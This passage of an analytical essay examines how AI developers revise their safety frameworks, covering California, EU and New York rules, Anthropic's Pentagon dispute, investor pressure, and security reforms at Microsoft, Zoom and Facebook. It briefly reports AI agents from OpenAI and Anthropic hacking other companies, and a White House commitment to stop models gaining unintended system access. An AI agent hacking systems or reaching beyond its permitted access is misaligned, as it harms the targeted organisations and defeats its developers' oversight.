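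- Researchers who thought OpenAI was taking too much risk would have objected to its new priorities however smoothly it introduced them. This would be a content effect.
- Competitors and investors were eager to hire or fund such people. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Sutskever helped start a new company in June.

OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders had resigned, so the disbanding cannot have caused their resignations, though a shortage of computing power may have contributed to both.

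In November 2023, almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and the company reversed course before many did. In 2024, perhaps 14 people out of a much larger workforce left, but the company carried on, and by October investors valued it at $157 billion. The risk of a reform therefore seems to depend heavily on who objects to it. At a developer where most employees build and sell products, tightening a commitment may antagonize many more people than loosening one. This is a conjecture from two episodes at a single company, and elsewhere enough staff could care about safety to make loosening riskier.

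### Surviving firms and public safety

A firm's survival can be a misleading measure of whether it was right to change a safety commitment. After changing a commitment, one developer might lose half its safety researchers, release its models sooner and become more valuable. Another might adopt a strict new test, lose customers to a less careful rival and close. Judged by survival, the first developer made the better change, though the public may be worse off for it. A developer's failure could also add to the danger if nobody remained responsible for models already in use.

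The process effect still matters for safety because a reorganization can weaken supervision before improving it, as at Barings. To measure this at an AI developer, researchers would need dates and counts of missed tests, unfilled safety posts and incidents before and after each change. Developers mostly do not publish this information.

Repeating the Stanford analysis on AI developers would take decades. Its imprecise estimate of a tripled hazard rests on 28 failures, among companies that failed at a rate of about 4 percent a year. At that rate, the twelve AI developers with safety frameworks would take about 60 years to produce as many failures. Several of the twelve also belong to companies so large and varied that a mistake in revising a safety framework would be unlikely to make them fail.

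## How laws, customers and the public hold a commitment in place

People outside a company can also make its commitments harder to change. Suppose a bank chooses an AI model partly because the developer has promised to test every new version for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The bank's risk officers cite the promise when they approve the model, and its lawyers write it into the contract. If the developer later drops the test, the bank has to repeat its review, and it may demand a lower price or switch to a competitor. The developer could call each customer if it had only five like this, but not if it had thousands. Dropping the test therefore gets harder as the number of customers grows, even if the developer's staff stays the same size.

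Hannan and Freeman's 1977 paper listed outside sources of inertia as well as inside ones. The outside sources included legal barriers and the risk of losing legitimacy, meaning the public's acceptance of what an organization does. Outside pressure also pushes AI developers to loosen their commitments, because some customers and investors gain when they do.

### Legal duties when a framework changes

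Rules in California, the European Union and New York now cover how large developers revise their safety frameworks. The table draws on the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
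|---|---|---|---|
| Duty after a change | Publish the new version and a justification, if the change is material | Add a changelog of how and why the framework changed, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy | Same as California |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after confirming the update | 30 days |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on the framework | At least once a year |
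| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the EU's AI Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

SB 53's duties on frameworks apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer can change its framework without anyone's approval, and its justification does not have to convince anyone. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law does not define "material modification". By January 1, 2027, and every year after, state officials must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only those that determine which models and companies it covers.

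The duty to comply with the published framework may matter more than the 30-day rule. A developer that breaks its own framework now risks a lawsuit from the state's attorney general as well as embarrassment. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate against them. The law also forbids a developer from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

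The fine itself is small. The maximum is $1 million, which is about 16 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's average pace in the first half of 2026. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Only the attorney general can seek these fines, but private plaintiffs have begun to use SB 53 in other ways. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, a class action accused OpenAI of breaking a California computer crime law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

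The federal government may still weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### European and New York enforcement

The EU Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it had to show compliance another way.

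Signatories have to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", so a developer could fall short with an unchanged framework because better methods had become available. The yearly assessment must cover whether the framework is adequate for the next 12 months and whether the company has followed it, with reasons for any lapses. As written, these duties discourage developers from leaving outdated frameworks in place. But if most developers loosened their frameworks together, they might lower the state of the art.

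A company with a turnover of $30 billion could face a European fine of $900 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The European Commission can also inspect models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

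By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Because the inquiry concerns incidents, it provides little evidence of how the Commission will treat a developer that weakens its framework.

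Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose that they made these choices, so a regulator may find that a company has followed its framework without learning how demanding the framework is.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to California's law and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's law requires developers to describe how they "approach" subjects such as thresholds and protections, while New York's requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle"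 those subjects, a difference that could be important.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's financial regulator also has broad power to write further rules. The regulator might use this power to define "material modification." On November 17, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

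### Whether the duties slow revision or make commitments vaguer

The legal duties have not stopped developers from revising their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced eight revisions that developers had explained publicly, and five of them came after SB 53 took effect. The explanations did not improve either. Readers relying on the developer's own account could not fully identify 60 percent of the material changes before the law took effect and 67 percent afterwards. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused, and developers might have revised even more often without it.

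The duty to comply also gives developers a reason to be vague. Under SB 53, a lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay in its 2024 evaluations could count as a violation, though the fine depends on severity. If the policy had promised "regular" evaluations, nobody could have shown that the delay broke it. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework with this in mind will want to replace specific numbers with vaguer terms.

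But developers were already removing numbers from their frameworks before the law applied. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example. The company replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" in a revision before 2026. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds in this way. They may have had reasons other than the law, such as learning that a number was hard to measure.

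Illinois will test whether independent audits help hold developers to their safety commitments. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires independent audits every year (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will compare each company with its own framework, so a company could make its audit easier by promising less. But an auditor could also expose a vague promise by reporting that there was nothing to check.

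### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic responded to the new laws by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The framework commits the company to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. SB 53 requires the justifications but not the changelog.

According to Zhu, the changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website hosting the framework, so readers can see the changes the company reports but cannot compare the texts. Three revisions in about seven months suggest that legal status did not make the document hard to change, although a new document probably needs more corrections than an old one.

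Having two documents lets Anthropic experiment with its voluntary policy without rewriting the text that it offers regulators as proof of compliance, and a change in the law need not affect the rest of the policy. This may encourage the company to promise more than the law requires, since it can withdraw the extra promises later. It also makes the commitments harder to track. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy as version 3.0, it moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework, but Zhu found that the company's account of the revision did not connect the two.

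SB 53 can still apply to a voluntary policy that a developer keeps separate from its legally required framework. The law bans false statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, including those in a voluntary policy. A court might also decide that the policy is part of the required framework, whatever the company calls it.

### The White House Joint Commitment and public ratings

At the end of September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six are among the twelve developers with safety frameworks. The commitment has four points, and Duball describes its main elements:

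- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends;
- enough authority for the staff responsible for oversight to keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems;
- assessments by outside parties;
- an independent committee of each company's board to review internal reports on the controls.

The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". His list of agencies that would deal with misuse left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commitment may still make it harder for a company to back out, because the company would have to explain itself to a president whose government buys AI and controls exports of AI chips. A company that falsely says it is complying may also violate SB 53.

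Other commitments depend on public opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, with the stated aim of creating "reputational pressure". Its July 2026 edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Since the previous edition, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ to C, Meta's had risen from D to D+, and the other two had stayed the same. The overall grade covers much besides these pledges, so it is a weak penalty for breaking one. Customers also have little reason to leave a leading developer that has loosened a pledge if its main competitors have done the same.

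### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some customers want fewer restrictions. A biology company will complain if a filter blocks its harmless requests, and a military customer may object to limits on how it uses a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept this.

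Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage, and it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

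Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. Neither order was a final judgment.

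The Future of Life Institute still listed both limits in July. The contract was worth at most about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the company could afford to lose it, though losing other military contractors would have cost more. If Anthropic had given in, it might also have lost employees and customers who valued the limits.

Even if Anthropic had written the limits into its legal framework, California's SB 53 would have done little to hold them in place, because it exempts developers wherever it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that agreed to the Pentagon's terms could have relied on this exemption.

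In the same week as the ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which loosened commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did. One possible explanation for the difference is that anyone could understand the two military limits and an identifiable customer was demanding their removal, so giving way would have looked like surrender. The commitments in the scaling policy were longer and more conditional, and no outsider had as direct a stake in each one.

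### Investors, competitors and suppliers of computing power

Investors can push a developer to loosen its safety commitments without mentioning any of them. They value a developer partly on how fast it grows, and a safeguard that delays a model also delays the revenue from it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that companies whose value depends on expectations about AI make up roughly 40 percent of the American stock market. A slowdown would therefore hurt many people who have never bought shares in an AI developer.

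Contracts for computing power add a fixed cost. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's data center commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Suppose a developer pays $300 million a month for computers reserved for a new model and delays the model for two months to finish a filter. If it can recover half the cost by using the computers for other work, the delay costs $300 million, plus any lost sales. Skipping the filter might bring a $1 million penalty in California. A developer that expects such delays could reserve less computing power or negotiate more flexible contracts, but it would have less capacity when the model was ready.

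Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they gain from its growth as both investors and suppliers. This does not show that either has asked Anthropic to weaken a commitment. Both have their own safety frameworks, and an accident at Anthropic could damage their investment and lead to stricter rules for the whole industry.

Selling shares to the public may make safety commitments harder to abandon quietly, because shareholders can sue a public company that misleads them about a risk that matters to its value. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its products could lead to "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Reuters, which Duball cites. A public company can still loosen a commitment, but it has to be careful about what it tells shareholders.

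Competition makes it hard for one developer to tighten its commitments alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international system that could slow AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down by itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped write the petition, according to Axios. A binding rule for all developers would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of tightening. But it would also make a mistaken commitment harder to revise, because a developer would have to persuade governments as well as its own staff.

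## Security and safety reforms at Microsoft, Facebook and Zoom

No AI developer has had a safety framework for much more than three years, so none can yet show whether a reform lasts through a decade of growth. Microsoft, Facebook and Zoom have longer histories, and all three changed how they handled security, privacy or harmful content after they had become successful. Their workforces at the time ranged from about 2,500 employees to more than 200,000. Memos, regulators' orders and the companies' progress reports give dates for most of the steps.

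### The Windows shutdown of 2002

In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread across the internet through flaws in Microsoft's software. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names them, along with the "I Love You" virus, as the attacks that led the company to act. Microsoft had already tried smaller reforms, including the Secure Windows Initiative, which began with two or three people who planned to review all the code in Windows and report the flaws they found. Steve Lipner, who took over that work in 2001, calls the plan "completely naive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

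On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, wrote to all of the company's roughly 50,000 employees that if new features conflicted with security, "we need to choose security." Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it was more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), which reprints the memo, is more skeptical, noting that Gates's example of good security was a change to the Outlook email program that Microsoft made only after years of public embarrassment.

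The idea of stopping work on Windows came from lower in the company. Another Microsoft team had decided to do nothing but security reviews and testing until its product was good enough to ship, and Lipner's group proposed the same for Windows. He took the proposal to his director, his boss and a vice president, and recalls that nobody said yes or no. Then the company was suddenly shutting down Windows development. In the last week of January, about four people trained the 8,500 employees who contributed to Windows, filling a room for 950 ten times, Lipner told DevX, a website for programmers. On February 1, those employees stopped all other work.

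A year later, Gates wrote in *Gates Memo* that the effort had lasted ten weeks and that Microsoft had spent more than $200 million on Windows security in 2002. That was about 0.7 percent of the company's revenue of $28.4 billion in fiscal 2002.

Lipner remembers those weeks as chaotic, with the trainers barely one step ahead of the developers. Their methods for threat modeling, which means working out what an attacker would want and how to get it, were "immature and pretty awful". Even so, threat modeling uncovered half of the bugs the Windows teams found. The shutdown may also have kept the teams out of a competency trap, because nobody could go back to the old work for ten weeks.

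### From a one-time effort to a routine

Lipner and Howard (2005) acknowledge in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the work done in a few weeks during the shutdown belonged throughout a product's development. Microsoft then spread the work out. Each product team got a security adviser at the start of a project. The team had to model threats during design, scan the code with automated tools while writing it, and review and test the code again near the end. A central team outside the product group then judged whether the software was ready for customers, normally two to six months before it was finished.

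In 2004, Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, made this process mandatory for nearly all of Microsoft's software, effective July 1. Lipner recalls that the meeting about the decision ended early, after Ballmer said the company would do it and stop discussing it. Microsoft changed its stated priority in a day and its daily work in 17 days, but took almost two and a half years to establish a permanent process.

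The early results were encouraging. In the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft had to issue only one security bulletin about its web server, but Lipner and Howard, who helped design the process, thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions. Lipner later cited a test by an outside researcher that found almost a hundred bugs in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010. The test is better evidence because an outsider ran it, though it covers only one kind of flaw in one product.

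### How the reform fell behind

In September 2014, Microsoft moved its central security and privacy group into the division that ran its cloud business. Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that he had designed the change himself and that it did not reflect any loss of commitment. The group remained responsible for the development process across the company. Charney argued that a process built for boxed software on a three-year cycle no longer suited a company that updated cloud services continually.

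Microsoft's defenses fell behind. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers had a signing key, a secret number that let them forge proof of identity, and Microsoft never established how they got it.

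Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped entirely in 2021 after a large cloud outage and did not finish the automatic system meant to take over. The old key still worked two years later. Microsoft could stop manual replacement with one decision, but automating it required engineering work that no one made a top priority. None of this required a change to any published commitment.

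Microsoft also failed to notice the intrusion. The State Department discovered it in June 2023 using detailed activity logs. Microsoft provided those logs only with a more expensive license, even though Gates had told employees in 2002 that products should emphasize security "right out of the box".

The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had drifted from the principles of the 2002 memo. The 2004 process may still have been working, because it governed how engineers designed and tested software, and many of the failures in 2023 were in how Microsoft ran its own services. Engineers could have followed every step while other people left an old key in use.

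### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a program called the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, five months after the State Department's warning. Two months later, it disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email. The review board's report came out in April. In May, Microsoft said in *Security above all else* (2024) that it was putting security ahead of all other features and that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security goals. According to TechRepublic, the company also made security part of every employee's performance review and had its leaders check progress weekly.

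The board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved. Microsoft did not shut down development as it had in 2002, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* cites this difference to dispute the company's description of the program as the largest of its kind.

The newer program took much more effort. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work by April 2025 at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. The Windows shutdown took 8,500 people ten weeks, or about 1,600 person-years. Microsoft therefore put 19 times as much effort into the newer program, when it had four to five times as many employees. The comparison leaves out the work that followed the shutdown, and Microsoft has not explained in detail how it arrived at the newer figure.

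Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative (SFI) was still unfinished after 32 months. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three close to it and twelve with significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in methods covered 99.97 percent of user-device combinations and that the company had removed 1.4 million unused apps.

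These figures measure the protections put in place, not how many attacks they stopped, and they come from the company whose leaders' pay depends on them. Microsoft's first patch did not fully fix flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, and in July 2025 hackers used those flaws to break into hundreds of organizations. *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) reports that company leaders now say they are seeing results.

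Microsoft's greater size may explain why the second reform took longer, but the task was also harder. The 2002 shutdown affected one main product, which had not yet been released. The newer program covers accounts, networks and services across the company, and Microsoft has to keep them running while it changes them.

### Zoom's 90-day freeze

Zoom had about 2,500 employees in January 2020. Its *Shareholder Letter* records a peak of 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and an average of 300 million in April 2020, when much of the world was working and studying from home.

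Zoom had received warnings before this growth began. In July 2019, a security researcher showed that software Zoom had installed on Macs let websites pull users into video calls without permission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating the company by late 2019, judging by IAPP's *FTC orders Zoom to tighten data security practices*. In March 2020, strangers began breaking into school lessons and business meetings held on Zoom. The news site The Intercept then reported that Zoom's calls lacked the end-to-end encryption the company advertised, which would have kept even Zoom from listening.

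On April 1, Zoom's founder and chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologized in an open letter. He said the company had built its product mainly for large institutions with their own technical staff and had not foreseen that whole populations would use it. Zoom stopped adding features for 90 days to work on privacy and security. Its other measures included outside reviews, larger rewards for people who reported flaws, weekly public question sessions and a report on government requests for data, according to Android Authority. A week later, Zoom announced a council of security chiefs from other companies and hired Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, as an adviser (Zoom, 2020).

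Zoom made some changes much faster than others. Within days, it turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users, which made it harder for strangers to enter meetings. These features already existed, so the company only had to change a setting. End-to-end encryption was a new system, and its first preview came out in October. Bradbury's *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom* recounts that the company had intended to limit encryption to paying customers but gave way to privacy activists in June. The report on government requests came out in December, long after the 90 days had ended.

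Zoom's 90-day freeze on new features did not visibly hurt its business. Revenue more than quadrupled in the year to January 2021, to about $2.65 billion, because people needed video calls whether or not Zoom had new features. An AI developer that stopped improving its models for 90 days might lose customers to a rival with better ones, so Zoom's experience is a poor guide to how a similar halt would affect an AI developer. Zoom later agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action over privacy and security.

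### An order that came after the reform

In November 2020, the FTC announced a settlement with Zoom over allegations that the company had misled users about encryption and bypassed a security feature of Apple's browser. The FTC (2021) made the settlement final on January 19, 2021, by a vote of three to two. It requires Zoom to run a security program, which an independent assessor must examine every two years, and to check each software update for flaws before releasing it.

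The assessments continue for 20 years, but Zoom did not have to pay anything, as Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges* (2020) points out. A later violation could cost up to $43,280. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair, voted against the settlement because she thought its terms were too weak, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Zoom Settlement, Despite Acting Chair's Dissent*.

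Zoom made its main changes before the order. The investigation may have encouraged them, but the order itself can only keep them in place. There is little public evidence of whether it has done so, because the assessments are mostly confidential. Public attention still mattered in 2023, when users noticed that new terms of service seemed to let Zoom train AI on their calls. The company ruled this out within about a week.

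### Facebook's motto and its two privacy orders

In a 2012 letter to investors, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, explained the company's motto "Move fast and break things" by saying that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. On April 30, 2014, when Facebook had about 6,800 employees and 1.28 billion monthly users, he replaced it with "Move fast with stable infrastructure". He said that going back to fix bugs had slowed the company down. Facebook also promised outside app developers that it would keep its core programming interfaces stable for two years and fix major bugs within 48 hours.

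No public scandal forced this change. It is close to what Hannan and Freeman would expect of a growing organization, because thousands of other companies had built products on Facebook and needed it to be reliable. However, people's data can still be misused even when the software is reliable.

On the same day, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to information about a user's friends, but it gave existing apps a year to comply. One app had already collected such data, and the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained information on up to 87 million people. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had also let dozens of companies keep their access after the deadline, some of them until 2018. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for such a gap between the rules an organization displays and what it does.

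Facebook was already under a 2012 FTC order that, much like the later order against Zoom, required a privacy program and an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC, which did the assessments, judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned of the Cambridge Analytica problem in December 2015. An assessor who checks whether a program works as the company describes can evidently miss a serious failure.

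The FTC announced a much tougher order in July 2019, 16 months after newspapers made the affair a scandal. Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. It had to create a privacy committee of independent directors and review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and a false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties.

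This order changed more of the company's work. Facebook, by then called Meta, said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019 and that its main privacy teams had grown from a few hundred people to more than 3,000. But in 2023 the FTC had accused it of failing to comply fully with the order, citing gaps that the independent assessor had found. Meta called the accusation a political stunt.

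In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk reviews, including privacy reviews. Without any change to the order's text, automation could make the reviews faster and more consistent, or it could turn them into a formality.

### When a founder can override inertia

Meta, which had about 74,000 employees, changed its content rules much faster. On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech, and use automatic filters mainly for illegal and very harmful posts. He argued that the old system made too many mistakes and censored too much. The new speech rules took effect immediately, and Meta's US fact-checking program ended three months later.

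Meta usually took months to change such rules because it consulted employees and outside groups. *The New York Times* reported that Zuckerberg and a small group prepared this change in about six weeks and surprised even members of the teams responsible for the policies. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, later criticized the company for acting hastily.

Zuckerberg can do this because his shares carry ten votes each and give him about 61 percent of the total. Neither the other shareholders nor the board can remove him against his will. This weakens several of the mechanisms that make large organizations slow:

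- If two departments have settled a conflict with an informal truce, he can impose a new arrangement on both.
- Managers who dislike a change cannot expect to outlast him.
- A threat by employees to leave can still hurt the company, but it cannot bring in a new board, as it did at OpenAI in 2023.

A founder's control does less to shorten the cascade of work that follows a decision. Engineers at Meta still had to build and test the system of user-written notes that replaced fact-checking. The most immediate changes in January 2025 relaxed Meta's rules so that more posts were left alone, so their speed does not show that Zuckerberg could tighten the rules as quickly.

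An earlier episode suggests that Mark Zuckerberg can tighten safety measures fairly fast. In the autumn of 2017, after Russian operatives had used Facebook to influence American voters, he told investors that he would spend enough on safety to reduce profits noticeably. Facebook planned to double the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018, and it reported having 30,000. But this expansion took about a year and billions of dollars, while the loosening of 2025 took six weeks to prepare.

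A commitment that depends on one person can change whenever that person's opinion does. The limited evidence on how the 2025 changes affected users is mixed. Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of that year as in the previous quarter. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of Facebook views that included violent or graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent.

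A legal order backed Meta's privacy program but didn't cover content moderation, so Zuckerberg could loosen the moderation rules without anyone's approval. This may help explain why those rules changed so abruptly while the privacy program stayed formally in place. But political pressure also differed, since Donald Trump, who was about to become president, had long attacked Meta's moderation, while few politicians were asking for weaker privacy protections.

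Zuckerberg has the same control over Meta's AI models as over its social networks. Sam Altman had no comparable power at OpenAI in 2023.

### The reforms side by side

| Reform | Employees | Earlier warnings | Time needed | What changed | Known cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Windows security, 2002 | 50,000 | Worms in 2001 | 17 days from memo to shutdown; 2.5 years to a mandatory process | Text, practice and systems | Ten weeks of Windows development; over $200 million in 2002 | The process survived, but other defenses fell behind |
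| Facebook, new motto, 2014 | 6,800 | No public crisis | Text changed at once | Text and some practice | Unknown | Data access continued for some companies |
| Facebook, privacy order, 2019 | 40,000 | Order of 2012; Cambridge Analytica | 16 months from scandal to order | Text, practice and systems | $5 billion penalty; over $8 billion spent by early 2025 | FTC alleged gaps in 2023; automation planned in 2025 |
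| Zoom, feature freeze, 2020 | 2,500 | Mac flaw in 2019; FTC inquiry | Days for default settings; over six months for encryption | Text, practice and systems | 90 days without new features; $85 million settlement | FTC order runs for 20 years |
| Microsoft, Secure Future Initiative, 2023 | 221,000 | Several state-backed intrusions | Five months to announce; unfinished after 32 months | Text, practice and systems | About 31,000 years of work by April 2025 | Still under way |
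| Meta, looser moderation, 2025 | 74,000 | Political criticism | Six weeks to prepare; three months to end US fact-checking | Text, practice and systems | Unknown | Still in force at the end of 2025 |

Size does not predict how fast these companies decided to act. Microsoft had 50,000 employees when it stopped work on its main product within three weeks of a memo, and Meta had 74,000 when it rewrote its speech rules in six weeks. The larger companies took longer to finish reforms, but the table cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of age and the difficulty of the task. Zoom was also the youngest company and had the simplest product, while Microsoft in 2023 was the oldest and had the most to fix.

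Whether Zoom counted as large depends on whether size means users or staff. Its users increased thirtyfold in about four months, but it had barely started to hire the staff to match. It therefore had the public exposure of a large company and the short lines of communication of a small one. Hannan and Freeman's reasons for inertia concern the people inside an organization, so Zoom's quick response is not evidence against them.

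Each of the four reforms that tightened security or privacy came after warnings that had produced only small changes. Microsoft's engineers knew before Code Red that Windows had security flaws, and the FTC had acted on Facebook's privacy practices seven years before its 2019 order. Each crisis gave people who already wanted reform the authority to interrupt everyone else's work. If AI developers are similar, a safety team could gain a lot by having a detailed plan ready before an incident, as Lipner's group nearly did.

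Central authority seems to have mattered in two ways. Gates, Ballmer, Yuan and Zuckerberg could stop or redirect other people's work. Microsoft also had a central team that turned a ten-week effort into a yearly routine, and Lipner and Howard considered that team critical. The failures of 2023 are hard to blame on the central group's reorganization in 2014, because nine years separated them and the group had kept its main responsibilities. A central team can become attached to methods that no longer fit the company's products, which was the danger Charney wanted to avoid.

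Outside orders had uneven effects. Facebook's 2012 order, which resembled the one Zoom received in 2021, did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica affair. Far more changed after Facebook's 2019 order, which assigned duties to named people and came with a large penalty. Microsoft received no order. The review board could only make recommendations, but Microsoft tied its leaders' pay to security about a month after the board's report. The recommendations probably carried weight because the US government is one of Microsoft's major customers. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, so the board could not check whether Microsoft had followed its advice.

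### Three chosen survivors

All three companies survived their reforms, which is partly why their stories are well known. To see how this misleads, suppose 200 companies have a serious security crisis. Half halt product development to fix the problem, and the other half carry on.

| | Halted, failed within five years | Carried on, failed within five years | Halted and survived |
|---|---|---|---|
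| If halting is dangerous | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 70 |
| If halting is protective | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90 |

Both rows include plenty of companies that halted and survived, so a writer who looks only at those companies can't tell which row describes the real world. The Stanford study of young technology firms avoided this problem by counting failures too.

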